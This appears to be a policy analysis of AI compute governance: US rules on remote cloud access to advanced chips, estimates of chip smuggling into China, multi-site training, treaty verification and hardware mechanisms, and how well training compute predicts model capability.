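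BIS concluded in 2009 that its export rules did not cover computing power provided through the cloud, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that export controls barred it from buying.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit authority over this kind of access. The House text, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Remote Access Security Act*, covers a foreign person's deliberate or negligent use of a controlled item over a network from another location. BIS could impose controls if the use could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

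The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee. It was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill but argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly.

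A weaker bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS, 2026, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*). This could help providers that want to report suspicious activity, but it would do little to make reluctant providers look for it.

BIS has meanwhile used its existing powers over chips. Its January 2026 rule in the Federal Register sets conditions for licences to export certain advanced chips to China. The buyer must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users. The exporter must also list remote users located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran and five other places. This reporting requirement is close to a compulsory customer list, but covers only chips exported under these licences.

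### The November 2026 rule

The November 2026 rule on remote access requires a licence to export, resell or transfer advanced chips for use in a data centre that will supply computing power above the limit of about 760 H100s to companies that are headquartered in China or have a parent company there. A data centre that was already supplying such companies above the limit has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will consider each application individually.

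This limit applies to the chips' combined speed, whereas Egan and Heim's threshold applies to the total number of operations they perform. A speed limit is easier to apply because the operator only has to count chips, but it allows a lot of computing over time. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s perform about 2.4 × 10^24 operations in 90 days and nearly 10^25 in a year.

The limit also depends on what each operator can see. Linked data centres count as one, but a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators. It would then have 3,500 chips without any operator exceeding the limit. Whether the company could use them effectively for one large training run depends on how well training works across separate sites.

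Commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products an online shop displays or which posts appear on a social network, are exempt. The exemption is sensible if the aim is to stop companies from training advanced models, but operators will need to know what their customers are doing to apply it. A Chinese online retailer could say it was using 5,000 chips to recommend products while it trained a language model on them. Billing records would not reveal this, so the exemption relies on classifying customers' workloads, which is still uncertain.

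The rule also leaves a gap inside the United States, because it concerns foreign data centres and nothing is exported when a Chinese company rents chips in Texas. Wiley notes that the rule narrows BIS's earlier position on cloud computing but does not entirely reverse it. The Remote Access Security Act would still matter because of this gap.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is accepting comments on its remote access rule until 19 January 2027, and it may have to clarify a rule that it did not write. The press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had never seen this happen before.

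### Resellers and shell companies

A cloud provider's customer may itself be a cloud company. Suppose a reseller rents the 16,000 H100s and sublets 400 each to 40 start-ups. The provider sees one customer that could train a very large model, though none of the start-ups could. The provider's records would look the same if the reseller sublet all the chips to one developer.

Egan and Heim ask providers to investigate sublessors where relevant. A stricter rule would give each reseller the same duties as the original provider, so every company in the chain would have to identify its own customers. The November 2026 rule covers direct and indirect access, so adding a reseller does not remove the need for a licence. But a licence is required only when the party exporting or transferring the chips has "knowledge" of the prohibited use. US export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge,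 so ignoring obvious signs is risky. It will still be hard to prove what an operator knew about a customer's customer.

Shell companies are harder to detect because their documents may be genuine. Megaspeed, the company at the centre of the Senate's questions to Nvidia, was formally a Singaporean company. A check for owners with at least 25% of the shares would also miss five foreign investors with 20% each, unless the provider could show that one of them had substantial control. Egan and Heim acknowledge that US officials have struggled with shell companies in banking for years.

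Their best answer is that cloud providers have far fewer large customers than banks do. A provider that receives a $46 million order can spend several days investigating who is behind it, and the government can make its own enquiries. The provider can also look at how the customer behaves after it gains access. Egan and Heim suggest checking whether connections come from a country of concern and whether large amounts of data go there. A customer can disguise where its connections come from fairly easily, but a provider would still have reason to question a company registered in Singapore that regularly sent huge files to Shanghai.

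### Providers that develop their own models

Google trains its models on its own chips in its own data centres, so no independent provider can report on that training. Meta and xAI also run large clusters for themselves. Heim and colleagues say that such companies should not be able to avoid the rules by calling their computing internal. Egan and Heim instead left in-house computing for further study and thought the government would probably need new legal authority to include it.

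Even with this authority, a report from Google's cloud division about Google's AI division would be self-reporting. A regulator could compare it with the number of chips the company owns and the power its data centres use, but this would be only a rough check, because the same chips may also serve search, advertising and outside customers. The regulator would need to inspect the company's internal records to find out how much computing went into a particular model.

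Some providers also compete with their customers. Google and Amazon rent chips to Anthropic while developing models of their own. If the law required them to monitor Anthropic's work more closely, they could learn when its next model was coming and how large it was. Billing records already reveal some of this, so a monitoring duty based only on those records would add little risk. New monitoring of power use and network traffic could reveal more, so it would be safer to have an independent auditor do it than a competitor.

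### Privacy

Cloud companies sell privacy as part of their service, and customers may object if providers report on them to the government. Egan and Heim cite the 2016 dispute between Apple and the FBI as an example of how strongly the technology industry can resist such demands. They reply that their scheme uses information the provider already has for billing and doesn't require access to the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues add that privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation protect people more strictly than they protect companies.

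This answer works well for chip-hours but less well for the identity checks. The KYC files would contain the home addresses and identity numbers of each company's beneficial owners, who have privacy rights even if their company does not. Leaving the files with the provider, as Egan and Heim suggest for most customers, would at least avoid putting them all in one government database.

### Cost and enforcement

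Such rules have been expensive in banking, where US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, according to a figure cited by Egan and Heim. They expect a computing scheme to cost much less because it would affect only a few customers, all of them able to pay for tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing. That is convincing for the scheme they proposed, but less so for the November 2026 rule, which has a much lower limit and applies to foreign data centres that may be small businesses. If an operator has to add up the use of all its Chinese customers, it will need to investigate small ones too.

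A reporting scheme could also cost little because nobody enforces it. US regulators did not enforce reporting under the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few institutions complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Egan and Heim therefore want substantial fines for deliberate violations and rewards for employees who report them. Both measures would require investigators, and BIS already has too few.

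### Reach beyond the United States

Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers. They argued that it would take business from American providers, encourage China to rely on its own technology, and prevent the United States from seeing what Chinese companies were computing. Supporters of tighter controls think Chinese customers already had too much access. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), its chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomes the November 2026 rule as a way to protect America's lead in AI. The rule is something of a compromise, since it permits small rentals and allows BIS to license larger ones. How strict it is in practice will depend on how many licences BIS grants.

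Foreign operators may also object to American rules about whom they can serve. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls "contestable" some of the rule's claims about the legal status of data centres that served Chinese companies before the rule took effect. Those operators can point out that BIS had said since 2009 that cloud computing was not subject to its export rules. Their governments may have to take sides, because BIS has threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

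Egan and Heim would prefer an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. The task force publishes common standards and lists countries that fail to apply them. Similar standards for computing would make it harder for customers to move to a country with weaker checks, but governments would first have to agree on them. Until then, the United States has to rely on foreign data centre operators' need for American chips. An operator that uses only Huawei's chips has much less reason to tell BIS who its customers are.

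## How much computing power would stay outside the records?

Even a well-run register would miss some AI chips. Smugglers have taken large numbers of them to China, and companies sold millions more before anyone kept a register. China also makes its own chips, and armed forces are unlikely to declare what they hold. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) and its data on chip owners, or from simple arithmetic on those sources.

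| Gap | Rough size at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents | Who could supply the missing records |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips in China | 660,000 (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million) | Chinese buyers and authorities |
| Chips that China imported legally or made itself | About 1.2 million | The Chinese government |
| Smaller owners outside China | 3 million or more | The owners and the companies that sold to them |
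| Military holdings | No public estimate | Each country's government |

The rows overlap because sales data may still list a smuggled chip under the small company that first bought it. Excluding smuggled chips, the total is at least 4.2 million H100-equivalents, or about a fifth of the roughly 20 million in the world at the time.

### Estimates of smuggling

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. The article doesn't name the source of the estimate, but the figure is close to Epoch AI's median of 466,000 chips. Epoch AI counts those chips as about 660,000 H100-equivalents, because many were Blackwells, which are faster than H100s. That is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. Epoch AI's estimate covers only chips that physically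 reached China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch AI made two separate estimates of chip smuggling into China, one based on chips leaving the legal market and the other on chips reaching buyers in China. A smuggled chip has to do both, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

For the export end, Epoch AI listed cases that prosecutors and journalists had described, then reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations. It also had to assume a detection rate, the share of smuggling that ever comes to light. Nobody has measured this rate for chips, so Epoch AI drew on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and used a central assumption of about 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%. If 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases really reached China, the true total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 600,000 at 25% and 1.5 million at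 10%.

For its estimate from the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips. It then added an allowance for chips that never pass through such sellers. The median estimate was about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the export end.

Epoch AI compares its result with those of the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) and of a newsletter, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

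| Estimate | Years | Chips (90% range) | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The three estimates are less independent than they look, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI modelled the Chinese sellers much as CNAS had. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS called the listings data patchy and probably unreliable.

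Customs records provide some separate evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a gap of about $3 billion between Chinese and Malaysian figures, equivalent to roughly 100,000 chips at $30,000 each. Some of these may be chips that prosecutors have already described.

### What the known cases establish

The cases on Epoch AI's list add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them make up almost 90% of that. The larger one concerns the American server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors accused three people of conspiring to divert servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The servers were worth about $2.5 billion, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. One of the three, a contractor, has since pleaded guilty, according to Freifeld's (2026) *Super Micro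 contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

The second concerns the Singapore company Megaspeed. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 chips have about as much computing power as 111,000 H100s.

Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown's CSET told Tavenner that the known schemes together set a minimum for the total. Epoch AI is more careful and calls its 282,000 "neither a ceiling nor a floor", because courts have not yet tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. The Super Micro indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China, about a fifth of the total, though other passages suggest that at least half arrived. Megaspeed's missing chips could be outside China. A safer minimum is about 100,000 H100-equivalents, which counts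 half of the Super Micro chips, none of Megaspeed's and all the smaller cases.

The true total is probably well above that, since new cases keep appearing. In October 2026, five months after Epoch AI published its estimate, US authorities arrested a businessman for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million in servers. In the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI official alleges that he sold them to the Chinese government. At $30,000 per chip, the servers would contain up to 10,000 chips.

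Public records reveal much less. The research organisation C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months, and that 50 shipments worth $13.4 million had gone to Hong Kong and mainland China over three years. Together these amount to perhaps 500 chips. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, so the small total is weak evidence of how many others there were.

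### What 450,000 chips could do

If all 450,000 chips were as fast as an H100 and ran in one cluster at 40% utilisation, in 90 days they could perform:

450,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP

That is 140 times the European Union's threshold and about 35 times the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1. But the chips belong to many owners. One Chinese seller told the New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000. A buyer with 300 H100s could perform about 9 × 10^23 operations in 90 days. Even a buyer with 2,000 would reach only 6 × 10^24, below the European threshold. Some owners will also lack the fast network that a large training run needs, or will use their chips mainly for inference.

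450,000 H100s could therefore contribute at most 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP to one model. The total smuggled computing power could be higher, because many of the chips were faster than an H100 and there may have been more than 450,000 of them. The same calculation gives 2 × 10^27 FLOP for Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents, and 5 × 10^27 FLOP for the top of its range.

No one outside China knows how evenly the chips are spread among buyers, either. The Super Micro case allegedly involved about 80,000 chips. A buyer who received 4% of them would have 3,200, enough to complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in 90 days even if each chip were only as fast as an H100.

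Smuggling therefore matters a lot for finding individual clusters, but less for the balance of computing power between countries. Epoch AI's median estimate of the amount smuggled over two years is about a third of what Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026. Smuggling matters more to China, which had fewer chips to begin with. At the top of the estimated range, smuggled chips would have supplied most of China's AI computing power.

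### Older, Chinese and military chips

Most chips sold before a register began would be fairly easy to add. The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI held about 78% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so the US government could cover most of the stock by asking these seven American companies for their inventories. Chips held by smaller owners would be harder to add. These owners held 3 million H100-equivalents, enough for more than 900 clusters of 3,200 H100s. Most of them are probably ordinary businesses that would answer an official request, but a regulator with incomplete sales records could not tell which of them had left chips out.

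Chinese-made chips are a different problem, because the Chinese government could count them and foreigners mostly can't. Huawei reportedly made only 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, while about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally. For 2025, the highest outside estimate of Huawei's output is four times the lowest.

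The uncertainty is likely to grow. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* found that Huawei's production through 2024 and 2025 was sustained by a stock of dies made by TSMC, which knows how many it made. As the stock runs out, production moves to SMIC, a Chinese chip manufacturer whose records US officials cannot demand. SemiAnalysis forecast that Huawei would need at most 20,000 wafers a month from SMIC to make millions of dies, and conservatively estimated SMIC's total capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month. Shortages of high-bandwidth memory could still limit the number of finished chips.

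No public figure exists for military holdings of AI chips. In the United States, any Nvidia chips that the armed forces bought directly would probably fall under Epoch AI's category of smaller owners, whose total loosely limits how many there could be. Those chips would also have come from the same factories as other chips, so a register of production would at least show that someone had them. Outsiders can use neither method for Chinese-made chips in Chinese military data centres. A cluster of 3,200 H100s would be hard to notice on a large military base.

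### Training across many small sites

A rule that monitors only large clusters works if nobody can train an advanced model on small ones. Conventional training needs very fast links between the chips, which normally share a building or campus. Newer methods let separate sites combine their results less often. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research which found that start-ups had trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, over ordinary internet connections. The sites training one model, INTELLECT-1, needed to combine results only once every 38 minutes.

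Ten billion parameters is about a fortieth the size of Llama 3.1. The research behind that figure did not establish whether such methods could keep up with the most advanced models. Progress has continued since, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites papers on multi-site training that leading AI companies and smaller groups published in 2026. The 10 billion figure is therefore better read as a minimum than as the current limit.

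Suppose governments monitored every cluster of more than 1,000 H100s. A 10^26 FLOP training run over 90 days needs about 32,000 H100s, so avoiding monitoring would require splitting the run across at least 32 sites, or 64 if splitting it wasted half the computing power. Lowering the limit to 100 chips would raise the minimum from 32 to 320 sites, but it would also bring many universities and small companies under monitoring.

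If training across sites works well, a limit on cluster size makes a secret training run more expensive but doesn't rule it out. The total number of unrecorded chips then matters more than the size of the largest hidden cluster, so gaps in the records that look harmless because they are scattered become more serious.

Barnett suggests that governments could cap the memory in unmonitored clusters, lower the size limit, ask internet providers to watch for suspicious data transfers, or give the job to intelligence agencies. Barnett concedes that a competent adversary might defeat the checks on internet traffic. The size of the operation may be a better safeguard, since 64 sites need many more purchases, buildings and staff than one, and any of them could reveal the project.

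### A system for rival states

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California that takes the risk of human extinction from AI seriously. *The Closing Window* asks whether governments could still halt or slow the development of advanced AI if they decided to. It builds on an international agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025, which has these main parts:

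- States ban training runs above a set number of operations.
- Owners move all clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres.
- Monitoring equipment checks that nobody uses the chips for banned training.
- Governments track chip production closely, so that new chips go only to monitored data centres.
- States restrict research that would undermine the limits, including research on training across many sites.
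- Each state lets others verify that it complies.

People could keep using existing AI models, provided those models were not dangerous. Barnett thinks training is much easier to restrict than use. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it.

Barnett expects new chips to be considerably easier to track than older ones, which is the argument for starting with new production. Inspectors could watch the handful of factories that make nearly all new chips. A chip already sold could be in any of thousands of places, and a smuggled one may have left no formal record.

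Fast growth in sales would soon make the older chips a small share of the world's stock. But as Barnett points out, there could still be enough untracked chips for a large run. Old chips stop being a concern only when they break or become too slow to be worth running.

### Could the two sides believe each other?

A government could count its own chips honestly and still fail to convince a rival, because a list of declared chips cannot prove that no large undeclared stock exists.

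If China declared smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s, the figure would match Epoch AI's median estimate. American officials still could not tell whether the declaration was complete, because the estimate's range spans 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 400 clusters of 3,200 H100s. China would have similar doubts about American military data centres. Both governments would also have a reason to build up a reserve before an agreement took effect, as Barnett warns.

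This uncertainty matters less if the agreement bans only very large runs. Breaking a limit of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days would take about 320,000 hidden H100s, almost half of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggled computing power. Assembling and powering that many in secret would be much harder than hiding the 3,200 that could break a limit of 10^25 FLOP. Current counting methods are therefore much closer to adequate for a high limit than for a low one. But algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less computing power, so a limit that was safe at first would have to fall over time.

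The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep mistrust. Barnett thinks leaders might accept similar inspections for AI if they feared a catastrophe, but are unlikely to do so today. Satellite images, sales records and studies of power supplies could cover some sites that states refused to open.

Chips are in some ways harder to police than uranium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that border detectors can find nuclear material because it is radioactive, but chips give off no such signal. It also notes that the nuclear inspection system took decades to build and still has serious gaps.

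If the two sides could not trust monitoring equipment, they could switch off or disconnect their chips and let each other's inspectors confirm it. Barnett calls this a last resort, because the owners would lose all the income from running existing models. The measure would also cover only the chips each side had declared.

### Which tools are ready?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness. Some mechanisms appear at more than one level because a simple version is ready before a secure one.

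| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Physical inspections, monitoring of power use, cloud billing records, export controls |
| Near-term, needing engineering but no basic research | Chip registers, software location checks, identity checks on cloud customers |
| In need of research and development | Secure counters inside chips, proof of how a developer trained a model, off-switches built into hardware |
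| Speculative | Cryptographic locks that require several governments to approve a training run |

According to the taxonomy, the mechanisms a treaty needs most are also the least mature. These include mechanisms for checking what chips compute. An H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and an owner who wanted to cheat could interfere with them. Programs that recognise AI training from power use and network traffic reached 95% accuracy in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested them against owners trying to disguise their work.

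The conclusion is too pessimistic about counting chips. The taxonomy itself rates physical inspections, power monitoring and chip registers as well suited to a treaty, and all three are either available now or need only ordinary engineering. Two governments that wanted to count each other's chips could start by sending inspectors to factories and known data centres. It would be much harder for them to prove that those chips were not training a banned model.

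According to one estimate cited in the taxonomy, leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the more advanced hardware, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to enter use. If work had started in April 2026, the hardware would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Governments have the power to demand such features because chipmaking is concentrated, which the taxonomy says should last until sometime between 2032 and 2036. The two periods overlap, so a delay of a few years could make the effort useless.

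Both sets of dates are uncertain. The readiness ratings are based on one researcher's reading of published work, without a formal survey of engineers, and companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in private. The closing dates come from scenarios for how quickly multi-site training and Chinese chipmaking might advance, and nobody can forecast either with much confidence.

Security hardware inside a chip also has to withstand tampering by an owner who can take the chip apart. The taxonomy argues that it doesn't need to be unbreakable if an attack leaves traces that inspectors can find. Even a state with specialised laboratories could not realistically alter thousands of chips one by one. It could do more damage by compromising the design or the factory, since that would affect every chip in a production run. An agreement between the United States and China would face this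 problem, because each side would have to trust monitoring hardware in chips the other had made.

### Are chips a weakening chokepoint?

Some researchers doubt that control over chips will last long enough to support compute governance. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry. In one economic model that the taxonomy describes, very strict export controls can backfire by speeding up a rival's efforts to replace the restricted goods. Another critic, Mueller, argues that AI computing is just ordinary distributed computing, so governing it would require control over all of that infrastructure, which Mueller considers unrealistic at best.

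Selling China more chips does not seem to change its plans either. In December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, the most powerful AI chip the United States had approved for China. Tang and Tran (2026) conclude in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that these sales help Chinese companies train advanced models in the short term but do not appear to have weakened China's drive to replace American technology. This partly undercuts the worry that strict controls will backfire, since they may add little to China's motivation if it builds its own industry whether or not it can buy American chips.

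McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, replies that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia and that the United States should keep its controls. Production figures support the first claim for the period they cover. In 2024, China's legal imports from Nvidia were about five times Huawei's reported output of the 910B, and Epoch AI thinks China's inability to make enough chips is probably the most important reason Western hardware dominates. The figures are less useful for forecasting because SMIC has been expanding and Huawei's earlier output relied on dies from TSMC.

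Much of the disagreement is about the United States' power to deny chips to China, which it will lose if Chinese factories can meet China's needs. A treaty between the two countries depends more on counting chips, which is possible as long as few factories make them. If China let inspectors in, they could watch a dozen advanced factories in China and Taiwan almost as easily as a dozen in Taiwan alone. If China made more chips, its consent would be essential, because American companies' sales records would not show how many its factories had made.

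## How well does training compute predict what a model can do?

Records of chips and rentals can at best show how much computation was used to train a model. Laws that impose duties starting at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP rest on the assumption that this amount also indicates what the model can do. Training compute predicts capability well across different sizes of one developer's model, and roughly across developers in the same year. Over several years the relationship changes so much that old figures are misleading, and there is little evidence that compute predicts any particular dangerous skill.

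Much of the evidence uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests). In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the best model of 2025, scores 154.

### Models from one family

Developers can forecast some results of a training run because of regularities called scaling laws. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text, and its average error is called the loss. If the developer keeps the method and the kind of data the same, the loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows:

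loss = floor + A × compute^(−α)

The floor is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The developer finds A and α by fitting the curve to small training runs. If α is 0.05, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the loss above the floor, and a hundred times removes about 21%.

The curve assumes the developer divides the compute sensibly between a larger model and more text. DeepMind used about as much compute for Chinchilla in 2022 as for its earlier model Gopher, but made Chinchilla a quarter of the size and trained it on far more text. Chinchilla's ECI score is 111 and Gopher's is 104.

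A lower loss usually means better test results, but loss predicts test results less reliably than compute predicts loss. Meta's Llama models are a useful example because Meta published their parameter counts and the amount of training text, about 2 trillion tokens for Llama 2 and 15 trillion for Llama 3.1. The compute figures below are six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens.

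| Model | Approximate training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 8 × 10^22 | 94 |
| Llama 2-13B | 1.6 × 10^23 | 103 |
| Llama 2-34B | 4 × 10^23 | 103 |
| Llama 2-70B | 8 × 10^23 | 114 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 7 × 10^23 | 115 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 6 × 10^24 | 125 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 4 × 10^25 | 128 |

Within each generation, more compute nearly always brought a higher score. Ten times the compute added 19 points in Llama 2, and about 50 times added 12 points in Llama 3.1. The exception is Llama 2-34B, which did no better than the 13B model, but small reversals like this mean little because the scores are uncertain. The confidence interval for Llama 2-70B, for instance, runs from 96 to 117.

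Even within a model family, training compute predicts capability only if the rest of the method stays the same. Meta released three versions of its 70-billion-parameter model between April and December 2024, and their scores rose from 119 to 125 to 127.

### Models from different developers

Compute predicts capability less well when developers use different data and methods. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) compared models from many companies on two benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP scored little or no better than random guessing. Above that level, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, accuracy rose by about 17 points for the same increase, with much more variation between models.

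At 12 points per tenfold increase in training compute, doubling the compute adds less than four points on GPQA Diamond. Differences between developers can easily be larger. Baichuan 2-7B and Qwen-7B, two Chinese models with seven billion parameters each, came out eight days apart in September 2023. Their training compute could differ only because of how much text they were trained on, but Qwen-7B scored 105 on the ECI and Baichuan 2-7B scored 92. That gap is about two-thirds of the gain from a tenfold increase in compute in Llama 2, though both scores are very uncertain. Falcon-180B, from the United Arab Emirates, came out the same month and scored 111, slightly below Llama 2-70B, although it used about 2.6 times as many operations per training token.

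Denain also warns that the trends leave out many of the best models, such as OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI had no estimate of their compute. This gap is serious because pretraining compute probably matters least for models like o1, which OpenAI trained after pretraining to reason at length before answering.

### The best score a compute budget can buy

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) dealt with the variation between developers by estimating the best score a model could realistically reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, after the usual later stages of training.

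They used results for about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, and tested about 2,400 more themselves. Many of these are variants that different groups made by further training the same base model. Models with the same pretraining compute can therefore have very different scores.

For each of six benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues drew a curve that about 98% of models should fall below. They avoided using the very highest score because a few models always have freakish results. The curve has this form:

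best score = minimum + height × S(a + b × log10 of compute)

S is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, so the score climbs slowly at first, then faster, and then levels off near a ceiling. The fitting procedure penalises each model that scores above the curve about 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, which leaves about 2% of models above the curve.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Estimated best score at 10^24 FLOP | Did the limit stay stable? |
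|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% | Mostly, after an early shift |
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 70% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 56% | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% | No, it kept rising |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Yes |

To test stability, the team divided the leaderboard's models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and checked it against the next. On the four stable benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. That margin is loose, because a share of 96% means twice as many models beat the curve as expected. Across all six benchmarks, the S-curve missed the target by 2.2 points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

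Zhang and colleagues' own tests provide better evidence, since many of the models they tested came out up to a year after the leaderboard closed. Nearly all the scores still fell below the old curves except in mathematics, where the limit rose mainly for models with the most compute. Pretraining compute therefore gave a fairly durable estimate of what was possible for open models on tests of knowledge.

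Compute also predicted this upper limit more reliably than it predicted the scores of base models, which have only been pretrained. Larger base models often scored below smaller ones. Base models were close to the limit on MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics and instruction-following. A base model's score can therefore badly understate how capable someone could later make it.

The study's main weakness is that it checked its curves only within the range of compute that both the older and newer models covered. It fitted a similar S-curve to closed models with known compute, but it cannot show the limits for leading models whose developers keep their compute secret.

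### The same compute in a later year

Denain found that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 did better than older ones trained with the same compute. The cause is algorithmic progress, which includes better data as well as better programs.

Zhang and colleagues used regression, a statistical method that separates the effects of several factors, to estimate how much of a model's score comes from its size and how much from its release date. Over the period their data covers, the best score that a 13-billion-parameter model could reach rose from 3% to 94% in mathematics and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro.

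The second result comes from a regression on model size, while their finding that the limit on MMLU-Pro was stable concerned compute, so the two don't necessarily conflict. Some of the apparent progress of small models comes from extra compute, because developers have been training them on more and more text. A 13-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10^22 FLOP to train on 1 trillion tokens and about 1.2 × 10^24 on 15 trillion.

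Epoch AI similarly divides the gains in its own index between training compute and better software. But neither analysis accounts for differences between developers. If one company has better data than another in the same year, a regression on size and date treats its advantage as random variation. The accuracy of the division between compute and date also depends on the compute estimates, which are missing for many of the best models.

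Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. Published estimates of the reduction range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold per year. After two years at the low rate, a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP would need about 10^25, which 3,500 H100s could perform in 90 days. At the high rate, it would need about 3 × 10^22, which nine H100s could perform in the same time.

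The choice of models explains some of this range. Llama 3.1-8B matched the score of Llama 2-70B a year later with only slightly less compute, which suggests almost no progress. But in December 2024, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 131, three points above Llama 3.1-405B. Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Its training took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/43 of the compute used for Llama 3.1-405B five months earlier.

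Neither pair is typical. Meta trained its 8B model on far more text than was efficient because a small model costs less to run. A developer could therefore have reached the same score with less training compute. Microsoft trained Phi-4 partly on text written by a larger model, whose compute the figure leaves out. Estimates based on whichever model matches an old one with the least compute will tend to be high, because this method picks out cases like Phi-4.

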